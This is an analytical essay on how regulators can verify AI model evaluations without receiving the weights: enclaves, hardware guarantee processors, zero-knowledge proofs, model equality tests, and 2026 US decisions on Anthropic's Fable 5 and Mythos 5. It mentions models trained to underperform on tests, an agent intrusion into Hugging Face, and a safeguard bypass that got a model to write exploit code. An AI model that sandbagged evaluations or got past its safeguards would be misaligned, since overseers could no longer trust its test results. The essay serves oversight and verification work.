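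A regulator needs stronger protection from secure hardware than most customers do, because the developer it is checking may own the machines and have a reason to attack them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now. It places enclaves that could prove to a regulator what an AI chip had done in the research and development category, which covers plausible ideas that lack working prototypes.

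Ansari published the ratings in April, before Google DeepMind announced its pilot. That pilot now looks like a working prototype for a short test on one GPU, a use for which Ansari already thought enclaves were better suited. The rating still seems reasonable for a frontier model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them just to hold its weights, and every connection between the chips would also need protection. The OpenMined pilot's list of unsolved problems includes the risk that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model.

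It isn't clear how much of this problem remains. Ansari says that secure GPUs don't yet support work spread over several chips, but cites a report from April 2025. According to the same report, Nvidia had suggested that it would add support in its next generation of GPUs, which is now in commercial use. A regulator should ask for a demonstration with a model of the relevant size before assuming either that the limit remains or that Nvidia has removed it.

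*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, which would monitor everything going in or out and sign records of it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processors would exchange signed records, so they could attest to work spread over any number of chips.

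Besides reporting test results, such a device could require a test at regular intervals during training and halt training if the model passed a capability threshold. This would make the threshold much harder to ignore, but whoever set the rules would have great power over every data centre that used the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

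They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari rates the idea as needing research and development. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work had started when his paper came out, regulators could have relied on these mechanisms widely between late 2031 and 2034. Regulators making decisions about the models of 2026 and 2027 have to work with existing enclaves.

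### A genuine record of a bad test

A signed record can show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes this point about a system that would help officials score grant applications. Attestation could prove that the approved model applied the approved rules to an unaltered application, but not that the resulting score was fair.

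SWE-bench Verified shows that a respected test can be badly flawed. It was a leading benchmark of programming ability, with 500 problems from real software projects, and was called "Verified" because people had already checked the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

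That is at least 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. An enclave would have run them as written and signed results that marked correct solutions as wrong, making models look weaker than they are. It would also have signed the inflated scores of models that had seen the problems before. The signature would not have revealed either error.

Keeping the questions secret could make such mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it could read the problems, but a developer that never sees the regulator's questions can't object to a faulty one. The regulator should therefore have independent experts check the questions before using them, and publish old sets once it has replaced them, except any that would be dangerous to release. Since the signed record contains a fingerprint of the questions, anyone could confirm that the published set was the one the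 regulator used.

Attestation doesn't help with elicitation either. If the agreed program allows one attempt per network, the record will accurately show the result of one attempt. Petrie and colleagues also say that making tests reliable is a very difficult open problem when a developer has trained its model to underperform on them. Enclaves could still give testers better tools. Schnabl and colleagues note that their preparation step could include further training, so a regulator might train Tarn-2 on secret hacking examples without receiving the weights. This training would need much more computing power than the pilots used.

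### Runs that nobody publishes

Attestation doesn't stop Tarn from hiding its first run. If Tarn wrote its own test and ran it in an enclave on its own premises, it could throw away the genuine record of 14 break-ins and send the regulator only the equally genuine record of three.

This is much harder if the regulator holds the questions, because Tarn needs the regulator to upload them again for each run. Tarn might still switch off the machine if a run seemed to be going badly. Trask and colleagues say that whichever side launches the enclave can turn it off. The regulator could launch the enclave itself, or count any unexplained shutdown as a failed inspection.

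Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processors might eventually help with tests that Tarn designs. If every chip in a data centre kept a signed record of its work, the developer could show that the records added up to the centre's full capacity, leaving none for unrecorded work. These totals would have to be very precise, however, because a test of 50 networks might use only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

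### Trust in the chip maker

Users must still trust the chip manufacturers, a problem that Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, summed up as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", after Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. If a manufacturer leaked its certification keys, someone could forge records that passed every check. In the group's demonstration, users also had to trust Microsoft, whose cloud ran software that outsiders couldn't inspect.

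Trask and colleagues argue that the chip maker and the cloud company would have to collude to cheat a user, and that users may reasonably think this unlikely. The argument is strongest when these are separate companies with no stake in the result. In the Schnabl prototype, AWS supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud. In the Google DeepMind pilot, Nvidia made the GPU, but the developer and the cloud company were both part of Google. Google would still have needed to break the protections on Nvidia's GPU to read the prompts, but it had physical control of the machine. An evaluator with very sensitive questions should prefer a cloud that the developer doesn't own.

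A foreign regulator may also worry that the US government might pressure Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which are all American companies. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be fully open and every interested country to be able to monitor its manufacture.

Using several makers' hardware helps only partly. If Tarn-2 got the same score in enclaves from three manufacturers, a forger would have to defeat all three. But each enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, so a thief would need to defeat only one. Because of this trade-off, which Schnabl and colleagues accept, a regulator should use several makers' hardware when it mainly fears a false result and one maker's when it mainly fears a leak.

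Researchers have compromised secure hardware from several manufacturers, so a regulator should expect it to happen again. The signed record helps a little because it identifies the version of the chip's internal software, and the regulator can reject versions with known flaws. If someone found a serious flaw after Tarn-2's approval, the regulator would have to repeat the test on repaired hardware, because it could no longer be sure that the original record was genuine.

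## Cryptographic proofs and checks that the model is the same

Cryptographic proofs let a regulator check a developer's calculation without trusting the developer or the maker of its chips. The developer publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights, then proves that a particular answer came from those weights. After approval, the same code can help show that customers are getting the model the regulator tested.

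### Fixing the weights with a commitment

Before testing begins, Tarn can publish a *commitment* to Tarn-2's weights:

*c* = *H*(*W*, *r*)

*W* is the file of weights, and *r* is a long random number that Tarn keeps secret. *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

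If a toy model has only two weights, 3 and 5, Tarn hashes them together with *r* and publishes *c*. If there is a dispute later, Tarn can reveal all three numbers and anyone can recompute *c*. Tarn can't claim the weights were 3 and 6, because it would have to find another *r* that gave the same *c*.

The random number *r* keeps the weights secret. If both weights were whole numbers from 0 to 99, there would be only 10,000 possible pairs, and without *r* anyone could hash each pair until one matched *c*. Nobody could guess a real model's weights this way, but *r* still prevents someone with a leaked file from using *c* to confirm that the file is genuine.

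A commitment fixes which file Tarn is referring to, but it doesn't prove anything about what the model can do, since Tarn could commit to a file of random digits. Even the size of a committed model can be misleading. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, which fills a nominally large model with zeros or other specially arranged weights so that much of its calculation becomes trivial.

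### Linking the weights to an answer

Suppose the toy model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. For the inputs 2 and 4, the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Tarn can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince a regulator that it knows a *W* and an *r* that produce *c*, and that the model with those weights outputs 26 for the inputs 2 and 4.

| Public | Hidden |
|---|---|
| The rule: multiply each input by a weight, then add | The weights, 3 and 5 |
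| The commitment, *c* | The random number, *r* |
| The inputs, 2 and 4 | The intermediate results, 6 and 20 |
| The output, 26 | |

The proof reveals nothing beyond the public column, but that column may reveal a lot about the weights. Only seven pairs of non-negative whole-number weights give 26. If Tarn also proved that the inputs 1 and 1 give 8, anyone could solve the two equations and recover both weights. A real model has far too many weights to recover easily this way, but a competitor could still train an imitation on a large set of published answers.

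To build the proof, software breaks the calculation into small equations. In this example, they include *a* = 2*w*₁, *b* = 4*w*₂ and *a* + *b* = 26, and others that tie the weights to *c*. A large model needs many billions of equations, too many for the regulator to check individually. Many recent systems therefore encode the values as polynomials and compare them at random points that the developer can't predict. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a single false value produces a mismatch almost everywhere. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for one such system, under idealised assumptions about the hash function. A bug in the software is a much more likely cause of a false result.

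### From one answer to a whole test

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, extended this method from single answers to complete tests. (A zkSNARK is a type of short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the developer.)

During setup, software converts the model into a fixed list of equations and produces two keys. The developer uses the proving key, which is very large, and everyone else uses a small verification key.

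The developer then runs the model on the test questions as usual and saves the inputs and outputs. For each answer, it uses the proving key, the secret weights, the question and the answer to generate a proof that contains a hash of the weights. It can generate the proof after giving the answer, an approach that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

To verify the test, a regulator checks each proof with the verification key, confirms that they all contain the same hash, and adds up the score. This exposes every answer. If the developer objects, a further proof can cover the scoring, so that only the total becomes public.

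The setup also needs secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. South and colleagues use numbers from a public procedure with many contributors, which is secure if at least one contributor destroyed their share. Systems built on hash functions, such as Sable, avoid this problem.

The proofs cover what the model calculated, but not what happened outside it. This matters little for a multiple-choice test, but if the model writes a program, someone must also show that the program ran correctly. For Tarn-2, the regulator could run the 50 simulated networks on its own machines, send their output to the model, and ask for a proof of each reply. It would then see any break-in for itself. However, this would reveal the test to Tarn, whereas an enclave could keep it hidden.

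Tarn could also repeat a run until the model happened to fail, and prove only that run. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the regulator should supply the random number, called a seed, that determines these choices. Sable's proofs can cover the seed. The regulator should treat a missing proof as a failed inspection, as it would an enclave that shuts down without explanation.

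### What proofs cost in 2026

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 weights. Generating a proof for one token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with seven billion weights. Solberg gives results for Sable and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. FlashProve-Next is a separate project by Song, an independent researcher.

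| System and model | Weights | Work covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | About 18.8 MB per text | Not given by Solberg |
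| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | A random sample of the work behind one reply | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |

(A MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.) The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. FlashProve handles by far the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick, but that model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the text. Sable checks every token in a reply, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends Sable for open models.

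Other published figures should be read with caution. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists the zkPyTorch system at 150 seconds per token for a model with eight billion weights. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the paper this figure comes from describes no experimental set-up.

Most of the computation must be repeated for every answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, notes that the developer commits to the weights only once and can reuse the commitment in later audits. Solberg reports that proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it. Secure hardware is much faster, with a slowdown of about 3% to 15% in the figures Song cites.

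Sable also changes the model slightly. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and tiny differences in rounding can change an answer, so its proofs cover a version that uses only whole numbers. When both versions chose their most likely next token, they agreed 86.3% of the time. On a broad knowledge test, the whole-number version scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. A regulator would therefore be testing a slightly weaker model than the one customers use, unless Tarn also sold the whole-number version.

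### An estimate for a long hacking test

Suppose a regulator wants ten attempts at each of Tarn's 50 networks, with AISI's smallest budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The following is rough arithmetic from Solberg's figures for 4,096 tokens, not a measurement:

- 500 attempts × 2.5 million tokens = 1.25 billion tokens
- 1.25 billion ÷ 4,096 ≈ 305,000 proofs
- 305,000 × 92.5 seconds ≈ 327 days on one GPU
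- 305,000 × 6.4 cents ≈ $19,500
- 305,000 × 18.8 seconds ≈ 66 days of checking on one processor core
- 305,000 × 134.8 MiB ≈ 43 terabytes of proofs

A regulator could afford this, but the estimate is much too favourable. It is for a model with 32.5 billion weights. If the cost rose in proportion, the proofs for a model that used a trillion weights for every token would cost about $600,000. The estimate also treats each block of 4,096 tokens separately, whereas a hacking agent may need to refer back to a much longer record of what it has tried. Sable ran out of memory on a single text of about 32,000 tokens. The estimate covers 305,000 proofs, which is about 15 times the number at which Solberg expects a closed model's weights to leak.

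FlashProve hides the weights, but its default check suits short answers. Checking one-token answers to 500 multiple-choice questions, each fitting into 1,024 tokens, would take about 78 minutes on one GPU, in 21 batches. Checking 1.25 billion tokens one at a time would take about 370 years. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard.

The regulator can save money by asking for proofs of only some runs, provided it chooses them after the test. Suppose Tarn secretly used a weaker model in 11 of 50 runs, cutting the number of break-ins from 14 to three. If the regulator picked ten runs at random and demanded full proofs of them, it would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one of the 11.

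Some systems also sample the calculation within each answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes because it opens only a few paths through the model. Its proof is about 3.4 megabytes. Such methods can miss small amounts of cheating. At FlashProve-Next's default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Song calculates that lowering this limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the computation needed for the proof by about 6.6. The default might catch a company that switched to a cheaper model, but it is too loose for a safety test, in which a few altered tokens could turn a successful attack into a failure.

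### Checking the model after approval

The easiest check that the model is the same is a signed version record. When the regulator approves Tarn-2, Tarn signs a document that lists the commitment, the date and the approved settings, and it signs a new one before any change. This makes a secret switch easier to punish, because Tarn can't later claim that the name "Tarn-2" covered both versions. But the signature doesn't prevent Tarn from running a different model on its servers.

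Proofs attached to answers are stronger evidence. A customer or regulator saves an answer from the product and challenges Tarn to prove that it came from the committed weights. If Tarn answered 10% of requests with another model, 30 random challenges would include at least one of those answers about 96% of the time. Tarn would need to fix the seed for each answer at the time of answering, so that it couldn't later search for one that made the approved model produce the same words.

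South and colleagues point out that such a proof shows only that Tarn has a model that *can* produce the answer, not that this model produced it at the time. The difference matters little for a long answer, because another model would rarely write exactly the same text.

Rounding is a bigger practical problem. If Tarn sold the ordinary version of its model and used a system like Sable for proofs, the two versions would soon produce different tokens, and Tarn would fail challenges even when it was honest. FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this by accepting small rounding differences in the ordinary model. Song reports no false rejections in millions of checks of individual calculations, but the full proof of a reply shown in the table was for a very small model.

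### Comparing answers statistically

A regulator can also look for a switch without Tarn's help by comparing answers from the tested and released models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to both models several times and measures how similar the answers are. If the models are the same, an answer from one and an answer from the other should be about as similar as two answers from either one.

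The main test that Gao and colleagues recommend detected a typical change to a model about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%), using an average of ten samples per prompt. When they applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 of 31 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Customers of those services weren't getting quite the model Meta had published, but this doesn't prove dishonesty, since a service may have compressed the model to save money.

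False alarms add up if a regulator tests often. With a 5% false alarm rate, 12 monthly tests of an unchanged model would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. If the regulator repeated each failed test on new samples and acted only after two failures, the yearly figure would fall to about 3%. But if each test had a 77.4% chance of catching a real change, requiring two failures would lower the chance of catching it in a given month to about 60%. These calculations assume the tests are independent.

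A developer could try to escape detection by switching models for only some requests. Song cites research in which model equality testing failed when a provider substituted 20% of answers or fewer. Newer tests do better. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, for cents in fees. Their test also met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest services they checked. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like normal traffic, so a provider can't recognise the test and send it to the approved model.

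The rank-based test needs a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own machine, and Mei and colleagues also score answers locally. A regulator without the weights can instead use Gao and colleagues' approach, which needs only sampled answers. During the official test, the regulator should save perhaps ten answers to each of several hundred secret prompts. After the release, it can send the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers. It must use the same settings both times, because otherwise a harmless change in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) could look like a switch to a different model.

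Passing the test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on unofficial resellers of commercial models. It warns that a pass doesn't prove a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. If Tarn gave Tarn-2 further training in hacking, the model's answers to history questions might hardly change. The saved prompts should therefore include some from the dangerous field, although the product's filters may block them.

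### Changes that should trigger a new test

Two products with identical weights can still differ in how dangerous they are, because their tools and computing budgets matter too. In an example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation for each answer.

A regulator could ask developers to commit to more than the weights. FlashProve-Next's commitment also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing tokens. A broader commitment would expose more changes, but the regulator would still have to decide which ones matter.

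| Change after approval | Does the commitment to the weights change? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, including fine-tuning for one customer | Yes | Repeat the dangerous capability tests |
| An adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs beside the original | Not if Tarn stores it separately | Treat as further training |
| Compression of the weights | Yes | Run a short comparison, and a full test if any dangerous score rises |
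| New tools, internet access or agent software | No | Repeat the tests that these could affect |
| A larger token budget or more attempts per task | No | Retest if the product exceeds the tested limits |
| Weaker filters or looser account rules | No | Retest the safeguards |
| A new system prompt | No | Record it, and retest if it removes restrictions or adds methods for dangerous tasks |

The regulator should require the test before the change reaches customers. Under a fixed list, the company has less room than under the EU's Code of Practice to decide that an inconvenient change doesn't count.

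The regulator also needs a rule for small changes, since a developer may update its product every week and fully testing each version would be impractical. It could allow minor updates after a short test, but compare each one with the last fully tested version instead of the previous week's. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised Tarn-2's break-in rate by two percentage points could take it from 6% to 26% without any single update looking important.

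Fine-tuning services need a different approach, because thousands of customers may each create their own version of the model, and Tarn can't put every version through a hacking test that takes weeks. The regulator could instead approve the service itself after testers have used it to make the model as dangerous as they can. It could then require a new test if Tarn allows more training data, longer training or new kinds of training.

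## How governments have decided without the weights

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later. In the same month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model. The published accounts of these decisions describe a weakness that another company's researchers found, tests by a government office, and promises from the developers. They don't mention officials receiving a copy of the weights, hardware attestation or cryptographic proofs.

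### Testing agreements in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models under agreements with their developers. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus from safety research to standards and national security. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to The Next Web.

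By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had never been available to the public. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, so that testers could check whether the models could help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, or act autonomously in ways that people might struggle to control.

But CAISI had fewer than 200 staff, and the companies could leave the agreements at any time. CAISI can't demand documents or delay a release, so a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model could legally sell the model without submitting it. CAISI's leverage comes mainly from the companies' fear that Congress will pass something stricter. Several draft bills would make its evaluations mandatory and let it attach conditions to a release, but the administration's dislike of regulation makes that threat less credible.

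The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their influence. The Next Web presumes that the results informed policy, but names no model that a developer held back or changed because of them.

CAISI has also had trouble with its leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to become its director. The White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to a company it was in a dispute with. People who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a government that excludes people with those ties will have few qualified candidates.

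### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made this kind of cooperation more formal. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

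The access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, so it may end well before the public release. The original draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies had wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, but it is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order.

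The order doesn't define "access" or mention weights. It requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders who might leak or steal the model. These protections would suit either a remote connection or a complete copy. The law firm WilmerHale, in a note to clients titled *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, expected developers and the government to negotiate how to handle model weights and trade secrets, and how long the review would last.

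The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's existing agreements partly fill this gap. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, noted that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations, which also cover biological and chemical risks.

Classifying the test should help keep its questions out of developers' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is relevant. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require it.

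The review section does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. WilmerHale concluded that developers would still decide when to release their models. However, the order preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

### The framework that the White House didn't publish

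Officials had until 1 August to design the White House's framework for testing AI models. A White House official confirmed in early August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, staff presented it to more than a dozen companies. Staff didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies have had to rely on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. The White House still hadn't released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

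What the public knows about its contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from 4 August:

- The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once they are public.
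- During the 30-day review, high-security environments would hold the models, detailed logs would record who used them, and employees' access would be limited.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

The third item is the closest any account comes to describing access. If "high-security environments" means government computers, developers would have to hand over the weights, at least temporarily. If it means secure areas of the developers' own data centres, the arrangement would resemble the on-site inspections described earlier. Axios doesn't report which is meant, or whose employees would face the limits. Limits on the developer's staff could also keep the model from changing much during the review, which would help officials establish that the model tested was the one to be released. But fewer engineers would then be available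 to help the testers.

Officials reportedly encouraged, but did not require, companies to submit models close to their final form instead of early versions. The accounts don't describe any check that the company then releases the same version it submitted.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A review before release matters most for these models, because officials can't restrict them afterwards. The administration may have wanted to avoid slowing open development, which several large companies had lobbied to protect.

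In September, according to Axios, companies still didn't know how to begin a review, who would carry it out or exactly which models it covered. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than a month before the meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry also didn't know the capability thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Companies can't prepare good evidence for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally.

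### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable 5's safeguards before release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Any such approval would have had little legal force, because no law set out who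 could give it or how long it lasted.

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the first of three letters.

| Date | Decision | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign national access | Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models |
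| 26 June | Anthropic may supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations without a licence; Fable 5 stays restricted | Anthropic has made progress on the risks, and "appropriate safeguards" are in place |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Commerce has worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and Anthropic has made further commitments |

The first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular items, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department can issue one without first writing a general rule. For this letter, it relied on its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control new technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

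The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. It couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. As a result, the export restriction also took the models off the American market.

The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally don't export AI models, because customers use them remotely, and that the regulations don't cover remote access. On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) raised questions about what the action meant for other AI companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone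 through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The government withdrew the controls within three weeks, before a court could rule on their legal basis.

### The evidence for the restriction

The public evidence begins with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

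Anthropic responded to the report in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

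This is a good argument against treating the report as proof of a new danger, because removing Fable 5 does little to stop attackers who can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but officials could have checked it themselves without anyone's weights, because the comparison models were publicly available.

The comparison is much less informative about what else the bypass might have unlocked. Amazon's examples may have been easy, but a prompt that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on a difficult one. Anthropic replied that it had set its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. To test that claim, an evaluator would need to try the same technique on tasks that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 could complete. It is unclear from the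 public accounts whether anyone did this before the restriction.

Officials may also have had other reasons. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, which relied partly on two anonymous White House officials, described an earlier dispute about who was using Mythos. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would receive it, and officials had agreed. They later learned that about 50 others already had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The two officials said Anthropic took days to name the extra recipients, while a person close to the company denied that it had withheld any partner's name.

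This account fits the letter better than the Amazon report does. The letter was about foreign military intelligence users obtaining the models, and that risk depended more on who received Mythos than on a weakness in Fable 5's filters. But the account comes mainly from people who wanted to justify the decision, and the government hasn't published the evidence that would show how much each reason influenced it.

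A copy of the weights would have helped very little in either case. Anthropic had already said that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so the government didn't need to show that the underlying model was dangerous. The disagreement was about Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos's users. Many of the safeguards were separate classifiers on Anthropic's servers, and the list of users was in Anthropic's records. Officials needed access to the complete product and the power to demand accurate records.

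### How the models came back

Commerce cleared Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that an annex to the letter of 26 June named the organisations that could have the model without a licence. The letter said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with someone else, but the department didn't describe the evaluation publicly. In *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*, Gold (2026) quoted Anthropic describing the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

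Fable 5 was for the general public, so approval depended on its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and a less capable model answered the blocked requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Even with a 99% block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt was independent. Anthropic's monitoring might catch that person, and the company said that any answers that got through might lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a method that nobody has reported yet.

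CAISI's opinion is the most useful evidence in favour of clearing the model, because CAISI could test the safeguards directly. But the public has only Anthropic's account of it, without the number of attempts, the techniques or the success rate. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the original decision to restrict Fable 5. If CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the department either acted before asking for CAISI's opinion or had a reason that those tests didn't address.

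Lutnick announced the result in a post saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His words suggest a kind of official approval that the June order specifically did not create. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

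The improved classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests. A regulator that judges a product only by how often it lets an attack through will tend to push developers towards filters that annoy honest users. To measure both effects, the regulator needs a test set with harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the testers and to provide computing power for testing. This would reduce two of the practical problems with relying on a small government office. Anthropic did not offer to transfer weights, and it did not say who would decide whether a model advanced the frontier enough to qualify.

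The company also proposed a common way to judge bypasses, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort is necessary to turn it into a real attack;
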